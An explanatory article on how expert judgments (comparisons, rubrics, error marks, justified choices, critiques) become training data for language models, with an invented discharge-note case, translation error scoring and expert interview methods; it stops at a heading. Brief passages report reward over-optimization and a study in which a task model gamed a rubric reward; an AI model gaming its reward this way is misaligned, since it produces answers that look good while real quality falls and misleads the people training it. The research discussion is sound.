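# Expert critiques and written reasons as training data for AI

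## What comparisons, rubrics and critiques each record

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text and then learn from judgments of their own answers. A person may pick the better of two answers, go through a checklist, or write a paragraph on what is wrong and why. Laypeople often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one in medicine, law or software, so developers pay specialists to judge them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noted in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for this work even though they had the strongest models. Specialists' time is expensive, and the format of a judgment determines how much of it can reach the model.

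### How judgments train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and then go through four steps.

1. The task model, which is the model they want to improve (research papers call it the policy), writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. People read the answers and judge them, most often by picking the better of two.
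3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred.
4. The task model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the task model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that having a person score every answer directly is usually impractical because it takes too much effort, training has to wait for each score, and people struggle to score consistently. Picking the better answer is easier than scoring, and far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the latter as a main reason comparison data works so well.

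Step three rests on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

With scores of 1 for A and 3 for B, the formula gives about an 88% chance that the person picked B. Training then widens the gap between the scores a little if the person did pick B, or narrows it by a larger step if they picked A, because the prediction was further off. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A comparison therefore doesn't record whether either answer was any good, and Lambert points out that the winner is often just the less bad of the two.

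The reward model is a learned approximation of people's judgments, and it makes mistakes. If a task model trains against it for long enough, its answers can score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call it over-optimization when the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. A common safeguard is a constraint that keeps the task model from drifting too far from the model it started as. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this constraint as part of the method.

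### The formats

A comparison records which of two answers a person preferred, without reasons. A rubric is a list of criteria with points, written before anyone grades the answers. A critique states in free text what is good or bad in a piece of work, and why. An error annotation marks a passage or step and gives it an error type and a severity. A justified preference is a choice between two answers together with the chooser's written reason. A written reason for a verdict is called a rationale, whether a person or a model wrote it.

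The literature does not use these words consistently. In the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, "critique" covers any explicit judgment of a single piece of behavior, often just a good-or-bad label, and free text comes under "natural language".

### Two discharge notes for one patient

An invented case shows how much the formats differ. A 79-year-old man with heart failure came into hospital dehydrated after a stomach infection, and his kidneys were working poorly. The doctors stopped his furosemide, a drug that keeps fluid from building up. He has recovered and is going home. The task model has drafted two notes to his family doctor.

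Note A fills a page and gives the diagnosis, every medicine with its dose, a clinic appointment and the warning signs the patient should watch for. Its entry for furosemide is only "paused". Note B is half as long and leaves out the warning signs. Its entry for furosemide reads "paused; check weight and kidney blood tests on Thursday, restart if the kidneys have recovered". A senior hospital doctor reads both and thinks B is clearly better.

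| Format | What goes on file |
|---|---|
| Comparison | B preferred to A |
| Rubric | A: 30 of 30 points. B: 27 of 30 points |
| Error annotation | A: "paused", missing instruction, major. B: end of note, missing warning signs, minor |
| Justified preference | B preferred to A. "B tells the family doctor when to restart the furosemide. A leaves it paused with no plan." |
| Critique | "Note A stops the furosemide and never restarts it. This man has heart failure. Without it he will fill up with fluid at home and be back within a fortnight. Somebody has to own that decision, and B gives it to the family doctor with a date. B should also say what symptoms to look out for, but that is one extra line." |

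#### The comparison

The comparison records only which answer the doctor chose. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both options were equally likely beforehand. If we could have predicted with 90% confidence that the doctor would pick B, her choice carries about 0.47 bits on average. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such signals "unreasonably uninformative", given how much developers have achieved with them.

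The lost reason matters because B differs from A in several ways at once. It has the restart plan, but it is also shorter and has no warning signs. A reward model trained on this one choice could just as easily learn to favor short notes, or notes without warnings. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of comparisons, which give so little information per label that reward models are prone to reward the wrong feature. More comparisons help, because length and restart plans will vary separately over thousands of pairs, making it possible to tell their effects apart. But thousands of comparisons from senior doctors are hard to get.

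Graded scales record a little more information than a binary choice, but the extra detail helps only if the training method can use it. Wang and colleagues let annotators choose among six steps, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, which raises the maximum information per comparison to about 2.6 bits. They also added an option for "neither response is valid". Developers do not always use the extra detail. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which people compared answers on an eight-point scale and the researchers then reduced each rating to a win or loss to train the reward model. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that collapsing graded comparisons into binary ones can improve the estimate of the true ranking.

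#### The rubric

The hospital wrote its rubric for discharge notes months before this patient arrived. Suppose it gives 5 points for the diagnosis, 8 for a full list of medicines with doses and changes, 4 for a follow-up appointment and 3 for warning signs, and takes 10 away if the note prescribes something the patient is allergic to. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that turns such a list into a reward between 0 and 1:

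$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the note meets it and 0 otherwise. A note earns points for including what it should and for avoiding faults. Note A gets (5 + 8 + 4 + 3 + 10) / 30 = 1.0. Note B misses the warning signs and gets 27 / 30 = 0.9. The rubric ranks the notes in the wrong order, and a task model trained on this score will learn to write notes like A.

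The graders were careful, but whoever wrote the rubric did not consider that a paused medicine might never be restarted. If the hospital adds a 10-point criterion, "says who restarts each paused medicine and when", A's score drops to 0.75 and B's rises to 0.925, which is the order the doctor wanted. But the hospital could write that criterion only after someone noticed the fault, which the doctor did in the critique.

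Even under the better rubric, Note A still gets three quarters of the points without the instruction that matters most to this patient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in training on medical questions. When researchers added up weighted criteria, the task model made up for missing a critical item by satisfying others that were easier to meet. Its answers covered more and more of the criteria, but they became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured on physician criteria held back from training. Part of a doctor's judgment is knowing which omissions cannot be offset by other strengths, and a sum of points does not record this.

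A rubric requires the grader to give a verdict on every line, so the record also shows what the note got right and where two graders disagree. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), an AI model graded answers against those criteria, so the researchers could reuse the physicians' rubrics for every answer they wanted to test.

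#### Marked errors and short reasons

An error annotation shows where a note goes wrong, what kind of mistake it is and how bad it is. It leaves out why this mistake is major, which depends on the patient's heart failure, a fact found elsewhere in his records. The format also fits some faults better than others. Note A is missing a sentence, and the annotator can only attach the mark to the nearest word. A similar format is common in mathematics, where annotators judge each step of a solution. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train on the step scores and discard the annotators' comments.

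A justified preference adds a reason to the verdict, usually a short one. Wang and colleagues asked for one or two sentences, 10 to 50 words, and had three to five people judge each pair independently. That leaves room for the doctor's main point about the furosemide, but not for her second point, that the better note also has a gap.

#### The critique

Only the critique records the fault, its likely consequence, the fact about the patient that makes it serious, how to fix it, and the doctor's view that B's own gap is minor. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose free text for *HelpSteer3*, a companion dataset, because, they argue, a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is, especially in an answer thousands of words long. Their annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences on each answer, starting with a set phrase, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", so that a program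 could still sort the critiques by verdict.

Free text also has gaps. The doctor didn't comment on the diagnosis in either note, perhaps because both diagnoses were right or perhaps because she skipped that line. A critic who sees only one answer also has no fixed standard to compare it with, so one person may call an answer "mostly helpful" when another would call it "slightly helpful". The *HelpSteer3* annotators could look at two answers before they finalized their comments on either, and the researchers found that this made them less harsh about small faults.

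The larger difficulty is that step four of the training loop needs a number, so a person or a model has to interpret the paragraph first. Kaufmann and colleagues describe several ways to do it. One is sentiment analysis, which would turn the doctor's paragraph into "bad" for A and "fairly good" for B, adding little to the comparison. Another treats a remark as pointing to the whole set of behaviors that would satisfy it, but it can be hard to tell how broad that set should be. The doctor may want a restart date for furosemide in heart failure, for every paused medicine, or for every decision that passes from the hospital to the family doctor. A colleague would know roughly how broadly to apply her remark. Tayal and colleagues arrange the training methods by how much of the wording survives, from those that train on whole critiques to those that reduce each judgment to a single value. They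 also warn that a model trained on whole critiques may learn to follow any critique, including a wrong one.

### What the extra words have to earn

Critiques take longer to write than votes and are harder to feed into training. Three questions decide whether they are worth it.

The result on graded scales suggests that recording more information does not guarantee a better trained model, so adding experts' reasons may not improve on using the same experts' choices alone.

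The reasons an expert writes down may not be the ones that led to her choice. The doctor may have preferred Note B because it was short and read like her own notes, and found the furosemide problem only when someone asked her to explain. Her reason would still be true and useful as a correction, but it would be a wrong account of how she judges.

Experienced clinicians often rely on what psychologists call tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words. A model that learns only from what they write will miss it.

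### Who counts as an expert

The answers depend on who wrote the reasons, and in the literature "expert" can mean a specialist, a crowdworker who passed some screening, or an AI model.

Some studies use specialists in the everyday sense. The annotators in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) were professional copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of experience. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, two of them senior communications professors, each made 1,050 annotations. The experts mostly agreed, but not always, and the researchers concluded that nobody should treat expert labels as the plain truth. Instead, they used the level of agreement among the experts as the standard for judging crowdworkers and AI models.

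The annotators for the two HelpSteer3 datasets fall between specialists and crowdworkers. Those described as "specialist" needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, or fluency for other languages. A chemistry degree is a real qualification, but it is a much lower bar than the expertise of the senior doctor with the discharge notes. Data companies recruited the annotators, more than 6,400 of them for the preference data alone. The general questions, which made up 46% of that dataset, required no specialist qualification.

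Readers often cannot tell who the experts were. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine learning papers, nearly all chosen because their titles mentioned experts or non-experts, and found that 51 gave no explicit criterion for the label. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers. It found some information on the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but information on training for only 18.7% and on language proficiency for 24.0%. The most likely explanation for both results is that authors readily state a broad category but seldom give the details a reader would need to check it.

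In much of the training research, the expert is an AI model. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use feedback from AI models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used AI models to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers, because rubrics by human experts in medicine and science were scarce. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on critiques from an expert model, Gemma 4 31B. In one of their settings, the student was also Gemma 4 31B, but the expert had access to the reference solutions and the grading criteria, which a doctor reading two discharge notes does not have.

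## Choosing between free comments, marked errors and justified choices

Experts need instructions whatever format they work in, and someone has to decide how long a comment should be, how many people judge each answer and what to do when they disagree. These decisions affect which expert judgments reach the training data. Several large projects have published their instructions.

### Free comments

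For *HelpSteer3*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. For each answer, three to five of them wrote separate comments of 50 to 250 words. Under the guidelines printed with the companion dataset, annotators had to avoid vague statements, lists and phrases such as "I think that". They could look up facts online but not use AI models. The comments kept in the dataset averaged 438 characters, roughly 70 words. Comments on code were longer, probably because annotators who checked an implementation found specific faults to write about.

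The researchers then kept three comments per answer, choosing the ones whose opening verdicts agreed most. If those three were still far apart, with one annotator calling the answer "perfectly helpful" and another "slightly helpful", they dropped the answer. They had read a sample of early comments and found that outliers tended to be mistaken.

This filter uses the verdicts and ignores the reasons. Suppose five doctors read Note A, the discharge note that leaves furosemide paused with no plan to restart it. Four see everything they expect and call the note "perfectly helpful". The fifth notices that the restart plan is missing and calls the note "slightly helpful". The filter discards her comment, the only one that mentions the fault, along with one of the other four. If only three doctors had read the note, including her, the filter would have dropped the whole note from the dataset.

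A careless annotator and an unusually observant one can produce the same pattern of verdicts. In a pool of 7,000 people, carelessness is probably the more common explanation, so the rule is reasonable. With five senior doctors, the rule could remove the comments the developers most need. The developers could instead show an outlying comment to the other four doctors and ask whether the fault is real.

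A separate group of annotators rewrote the answers using the comments, which gave Nvidia data for training models to criticize and revise. Some editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought were needed. When the researchers inspected samples of these disagreements, the commenters were right much more often than the editors. The researchers suspect that editors avoided faults that would take a lot of work to fix, which is a good reason not to make critics fix the faults they find.

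### Marked errors

Translation has a detailed system for marking errors, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. Users choose the error types that fit the job from a large set. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version now standard in machine translation research.

An annotator reads the translation next to the original, highlights each faulty stretch of text, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are:

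- accuracy, for content that the translator added, left out, mistranslated or left in the original language
- fluency, for grammar, spelling, punctuation and similar faults
- terminology
- style
- local conventions, such as date formats

A major error could confuse or mislead the reader. The reader would notice a minor error without being misled, and annotators use "neutral" for their own preferences. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, which is one or more sentences. If the text is too garbled for them to separate the errors, they mark the whole segment as a "non-translation".

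When the translation leaves something out, the annotator can highlight the corresponding words in the original. A doctor marking errors in Note A could likewise highlight the line about furosemide in the patient's record.

Each mark then adds points, so a higher score means a worse translation.

| Severity | Type of error | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | Any other | 5 |
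| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | Any other | 1 |
| Neutral | Any | 0 |

The score of a segment is the average of the annotators' totals:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\;\sum_{e \in E_a} w_e$$

Here $n$ is the number of annotators, $E_a$ is the set of errors that annotator $a$ marked, and $w_e$ is the number of points for error $e$.

In an invented example, a German leaflet tells patients to take a tablet after meals and to call if they feel dizzy. The English translation reads: "Take the tablet before meals. Call us if you becomes dizzy ." The first annotator marks "before" as a major mistranslation (5 points), "becomes" as a minor grammar error (1) and the stray space before the last full stop as a minor punctuation error (0.1), which adds up to 6.1. The second annotator marks only the mistranslation and gives 5. The third misses only the stray space and gives 6. The segment's score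 is the average, (6.1 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.7.

Most of that score comes from one decision about severity. If the first annotator had called "before" a minor error, her total would have been 2.1. Under these weights, five awkward phrases also count as much as telling a patient to take a drug at the wrong time. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping rankings stable with telling systems apart. That statistical criterion has little to do with how much harm an error does.

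The MQM standard has a fourth severity level, "critical", with a recommended weight 100 times that of a minor error. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. A hospital knows how people will use its discharge notes, so it could restore that level.

Annotators can also add some of the explanation that error marks lack. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators marked the errors, then corrected the translation with as few changes as possible and could add a comment.

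### How professionals changed the rankings

The 2021 study became influential because its rankings contradicted the official ones from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from that round. For each of two language pairs, they compared ten sets of translations, some of them by humans.

Crowdworkers rated the Chinese-to-English translations for the competition, and their ratings placed a human translation last of nine. When professionals marked errors instead, the same translation came second of ten, behind only the other human translation. For English to German, the competition's ratings came from researchers and translators. There, a human translation that deliberately avoided literal wording rose from tenth to third under the professionals' error marks. Freitag and colleagues think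 crowdworkers favor literal translations because those are easier to check.

Expertise, rather than error marking, seems to explain most of the change in the rankings, because a separate group of professionals who only scored each segment from 0 to 6 also ranked every human translation above every machine system. Marking errors did separate systems of similar quality more clearly, and it showed what was wrong with each. The study used machine translation systems from 2020, so its results don't show how today's models compare with human translators.

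### How reliable the marks are

Two professionals who mark errors in the same translation often mark different ones. Researchers measure the overlap with F1, a score from 0 to 1. If each professional marks ten errors and five match, F1 is 0.5.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how well human annotators agreed with each other in professional MQM annotations from 2023. Agreement was 0.51 when they counted any two marks that shared at least one character as a match. It fell to 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. When the category had to match too, agreement was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward style and 0.07 for terminology that didn't fit the context. Annotators also rarely agreed on which segments had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10.

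These figures suggest that developers can put some trust in where an annotator marks a major error, but much less in the category the annotator gives it. A simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation, drops the categories and has annotators enter the overall score themselves. In data from 2025, human agreement on the location of errors was no better, at 0.45, but agreement on which segments had no errors was 0.47. The two datasets used different texts and languages, so the simpler scheme may not explain the difference.

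Experts can agree almost perfectly when the fault is obvious to them. In a study by Almaghout and colleagues, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and annotators were told to score these zero. Human agreement on the scores was above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The four AI models tested had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores. Three of the four ran with little or no reasoning, and stronger models are now available, so the result may not hold for current ones.

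Much of the disagreement comes from errors that annotators miss. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review existing error marks without telling them who had made the marks. Some reviewed their own earlier work, and others reviewed a colleague's.

| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Colleague's marks, Chinese–English | Colleague's marks, English–German |
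|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81% | 83% | 62% | 67% |
| Changed | 8% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Deleted | 11% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| New marks, relative to the original number | 30% | 41% | 59% | 55% |

Translators who reviewed their own error annotations kept most of them but marked 30% to 41% more errors. Unmarked text may therefore still contain mistakes, and a model trained on annotations from a single pass will treat some mistakes as acceptable writing.

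A second pass also made separate groups of translators agree more, though agreement was still low. When both groups had reviewed their marks, F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. This version of F1 compares the marks character by character and takes severity into account.

People who review someone else's error marks may accept false ones. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to randomly chosen words, and the reviewers left 13% of them untouched in one language pair and 25% in the other. One translator kept 79%. Planting a few false marks is an easy way to find reviewers who accept whatever they see.

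Starting from automatic annotations can save a little time. Translators who reviewed them were 12% faster for Chinese–English and 2% faster for English–German, and the resulting annotations generally agreed better with reviewed human annotations than first-pass human annotations did. The translators still had to mark far more additional errors than the automatic systems, which used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, had found.

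### Justified choices

The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* told annotators to compare two answers on overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to consider length only when the answers were otherwise equal. They also told annotators to weigh the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. In their example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. The first answer is better, despite having more mistakes.

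Wang and colleagues again kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs on which even those three were more than two steps apart. Weighted kappa in the finished data was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute that figure partly to the filtering, so it doesn't show how often the annotators disagreed before filtering.

Limiting each reason to one or two sentences probably excluded some content. The reasons averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in an earlier Nvidia dataset with no such limit. About 49% of the short reasons contained a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", compared with 68% of the longer ones. The comparison is rough, because keyword counts miss reasons that discuss correctness in other words, and the two datasets cover different questions.

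#### Splitting a paragraph into single reasons

A paragraph of free text is hard to check because it may mix true and false claims. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, took 250 examples from each of the four subject areas in HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the written reasons into separate points. GPT-5 had to keep concrete reasons based on evidence, drop general opinions, and merge duplicates so that each point made one claim.

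The researchers read 93 of the lists and judged them faithful to the originals. They then kept only examples with three to seven points, because longer and shorter lists often came from poor feedback. They used the lists to test and train reward models.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100. The list had four points:

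1. Answer A never names the product.
2. Answer A uses hashtags, which don't belong in advertisements.
3. Answer A goes over 100 characters.
4. Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Anyone can check the third point by counting, if the limit was in characters. The second is an opinion about advertising, though it passed through a step meant to remove opinions. Splitting up the points makes it easier to see which ones need an expert to confirm them.

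Splitting a critique into separate points can also break up an argument. In the critique of Note A, the doctor wrote that the patient has heart failure, that he will fill up with fluid without furosemide, and that somebody therefore has to restart it. Once separated, these are a fact, a prediction and a demand, and nothing shows that the first two are the reason for the third. Developers who split critiques should keep the original paragraphs too.

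Experts can write the list themselves. For a second test set, on creative writing, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples in this form. They removed every example on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207. Some of the 143 removed examples may have been cases where good judges have different tastes.

### What annotators have in front of them

The same person can give much better judgments with better information. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators judge three similar batches of answer pairs, with more help each time, and trained a reward model on each batch. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

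| What annotators had | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the type of task, what a good answer needs and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the test, the researchers checked that the three batches were about equally useful for training, and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be chance.

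Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and run code with an AI model, and they had written rules for each kind of task. The experiment can't show which of these helped most. AI assistance alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because in a related test, labels from AI models working without human examples improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. HelpSteer3 banned AI tools, while Liu and colleagues allowed them as long as a person made the final decision.

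The annotators in this experiment recorded choices without reasons. Access to information probably matters even more for critiques than for choices, since someone who can't check a fact can still pick an answer but will struggle to say exactly what is wrong with one. For example, a doctor judging discharge notes should at least have the patient's record.

### Matching the format to the work

None of these studies had the same experts review the same work in all three formats, so the best guide to choosing a format is where each one tends to fail.

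Marked errors suit work in which experts can point to each fault and share a standard for judging it, as in translation, code or contracts. Before paying for thousands of annotations, developers can have experts review a small sample a second time. Experts normally miss some errors the first time, as Riley and colleagues found, and a second pass will catch many of them. If experts say that an answer with hardly any marks is still bad, the format is wrong. The faults are probably in how the answer is organized or what it leaves out, and the experts should write comments instead.

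Free comments are better for work that has to be judged as a whole, such as a treatment plan or a research proposal, but they can produce vague praise. When a user typed only "Tourism marriage", one HelpSteer3 annotator praised the answer for being clear and giving a full explanation, which could be said of many other answers. Another annotator pointed to a bullet point that added nothing. If most comments are as vague as the first, the annotators may lack the knowledge to find faults, or the answers may have few. If the answers have few faults, showing experts two good ones side by side gives them a difference to explain.

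That makes justified choices a good fit for tone, storytelling and design, where people often know which version they prefer before they can say why. However, annotators may start to reuse their reasons, changing only which answer they name. Wang, Liu and colleagues listed common flaws in reasons written by AI models, and the list applies just as well to reasons written by people. The flaws include mentioning only style, claiming that an answer is "more correct" without evidence, and praising one answer without comparing it to the other.

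An annotator who keeps giving the same reason may still be reading carefully. If the task model always leaves out who should restart a paused medicine, a careful doctor will write the same sentence about every note. Checking whether each reason refers to something in its own pair of answers can show whether the annotator is still reading. If the reasons do, the repeated fault should be added to the rubric, so that a grader can look for it without taking up the doctor's time.

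## Interviewing experts to get fuller critiques

Experts leave things out of written critiques even when they have plenty of room. With practice, the steps of a skilled judgment become automatic, and people stop noticing them. The doctor with the discharge notes may compare every paused medicine with the patient's diagnoses without being aware of it. She then writes down the fault but not the check she used to find it, although the check would be more useful to a model because it applies to every note.

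Cognitive task analysis is the general name for structured interviews and observations meant to recover such steps. Most of the research comes from training people such as surgeons and firefighters, so the findings are indirectly relevant to AI training data.

### How much experts leave out

A common estimate is that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they explain a procedure. Two small studies of surgeons came close to that figure.

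In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to place a shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing, in the main artery of the thigh. Four answered from memory, and five had surgical instruments and visual aids. The researchers picked the tenth at random for a cognitive task analysis interview, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting description. Surgeons without aids omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a far more complete description, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so part of the difference may be that this surgeon was good at explaining.

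For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open the airway, and later interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. They counted a step as omitted if it was on the list but not in the transcript of the lesson.

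| Type of step | Steps on the list | Omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The list had only five decisions, so three surgeons had 15 chances to mention one, and 73% is about 11 misses. One fewer miss would have made it 67%, so the exact percentage for decisions means little. But the surgeons also left out about 60% of the whole list, which is harder to attribute to chance.

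In the interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the listed steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards, so they still left out about a third. The list may also have been incomplete, because it could not include a step that every surgeon forgot.

Neither study asked surgeons to criticize someone else's work. A doctor critiquing a faulty note can react to what is in it, which may help her as instruments helped the surgeons. But she has little reason to mention checks that turned up nothing, so the percentage for critiques could be higher or lower.

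### The critical decision method

The best-known interview of this kind grew out of research on fire commanders. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) argues that experienced commanders under time pressure seldom compare options. A commander who recognizes a fire as a familiar type knows what goal to pursue, what warning signs to watch for and what response is usual. They consider another response only if the usual one won't work.

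If that is right, "Why did you choose this?" is a poor question, because the expert didn't compare options. The critical decision method instead asks about a real event in detail. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents it as an extension of the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954. The interview has five steps.

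1. **Pick an incident.** It should be one in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the previous three months, and they welcome mistakes.
2. **Hear the whole story.** The expert tells it from start to finish, and the interviewer interrupts only to clarify something.
3. **Build a timeline.** Together they put the events in order, with what the expert could see and knew at each moment. Drawing a map often helps.
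4. **Find the decision points.** These are moments when the expert could have acted differently, including in ways that only a beginner would have tried. The interviewer also looks for moments when the expert's understanding of the situation changed.
5. **Probe each one.** The interviewer asks about cues, which are features of the case that may have influenced the judgment, and about goals, similar cases, missing information and what might have happened otherwise.

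In the firefighting research, the color of the smoke was a cue to how hot the fire was. One commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a fire in which a billboard had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. An outsider who read only the order would not learn what the danger was.

Klein and MacGregor found it especially hard to elicit the cues behind decisions that experts had made by recognition, and easier when there had been time to deliberate. Interviews are therefore weakest on the fast, practiced judgments that experts also leave out of their writing. Even so, interviews with paramedics produced a list of signs of a heart attack, some of which appear before the standard symptoms, and the list became the basis for a training video.

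### From one line to a full critique

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides forms for a shorter version, the Recent Case Walkthrough. The expert describes a recent case, corrects a timeline of it and then answers questions about each entry. An interviewer can adapt this to critiques by treating the expert's reading of the answer as the case.

Suppose the doctor, at the end of a long shift, writes only "No plan for the furosemide" about Note A. The interviewer asks her to go back over how she read the note. She read the diagnosis, skimmed the list of medicines, stopped at "paused", opened the patient's chart and then decided that the omission was serious. The two decision points are opening the chart and judging how serious the omission was.

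| Probe | Question | What her answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | What were you looking for in the chart? | His weight. He had gained 2 kg since the drip came down, so fluid was already building up. |
| What if | What if he took furosemide only for swollen ankles? | She would call the omission minor. |
| What if | What if his kidneys hadn't recovered? | The drug should stay off, and the note should say which test result means the family doctor must call the hospital. |
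| Beginner's mistake | How might a new doctor miss this? | By checking the note against the ward's drug chart. Both say "paused", so the note passes. |
| Similar case | Does this remind you of another patient? | Yes, a woman whose family doctor took "paused" to mean "stopped for good". |

Her critique can now read:

"Nobody is responsible for restarting the furosemide. He takes it for heart failure and has gained 2 kg since the drip came down, so someone needs to check his weight and kidneys this week and decide whether to restart it. A family doctor may read 'paused' as 'stopped'. If he only took it for swollen ankles, I wouldn't worry much. Checking the note against the drug chart won't catch this, because the two match."

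Her answers to the "what if" questions show how widely her remark applies. Her answer about swollen ankles, for example, means she doesn't want the same urgency for every paused medicine. Her answer about the drug chart explains why a careful checker could approve the note.

The developers still have to check whether the task model had access to the patient's weight. If it didn't, the expert would be faulting the model for missing a fact it was not given. They should also keep her original line and the interviewer's questions, so anyone using the data can tell what she noticed unprompted from what she added when questioned.

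### Shorter interviews and thinking aloud

The critical decision method needs a skilled interviewer. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997), Militello, Hutton and colleagues simplified the approach for Navy course designers. Militello wrote in a 2026 retrospective that the aim was to make it usable by people who had never studied cognitive psychology.

ACTA has three interviews. In the first, the task diagram, the expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which ones take skilled thinking. In the second, the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks about known features of expertise, such as noticing that something is wrong, predicting what will happen or improvising. For each, the expert gives a real example, the cues and strategies involved, and the mistakes a beginner might make. In the third, the simulation interview, the expert works through a set scenario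 and explains the judgments it calls for. The interviewer then combines the answers in a table of the job's mental demands.

Militello and colleagues tested ACTA with graduate students, who learned it in a workshop and then interviewed fire commanders and electronic warfare technicians. The students consistently drew out information that came from the experts' experience and turned it into accurate training materials. The examples have less detail than those from a full critical decision interview. For critiques, the knowledge audit is probably most useful at the start of a project, to find out what the experts look for in general, while the critical decision method suits individual answers that are hard to judge.

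Both methods have experts look back on their work, while thinking aloud captures what they say as they do it. In the standard procedure, which the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed, people say whatever comes to mind without stopping to explain it. A doctor could read Note A this way in a few minutes. The recording would show the order in which she noticed things and whether she read the diagnosis at all, which her written critique doesn't reveal. It would miss any check so automatic that it never came to mind. An interviewer can recover some of these checks by asking, after she finishes, about the places where she paused or went back. Interrupting her to ask for reasons could change her judgment.

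### Whether the extra detail helps

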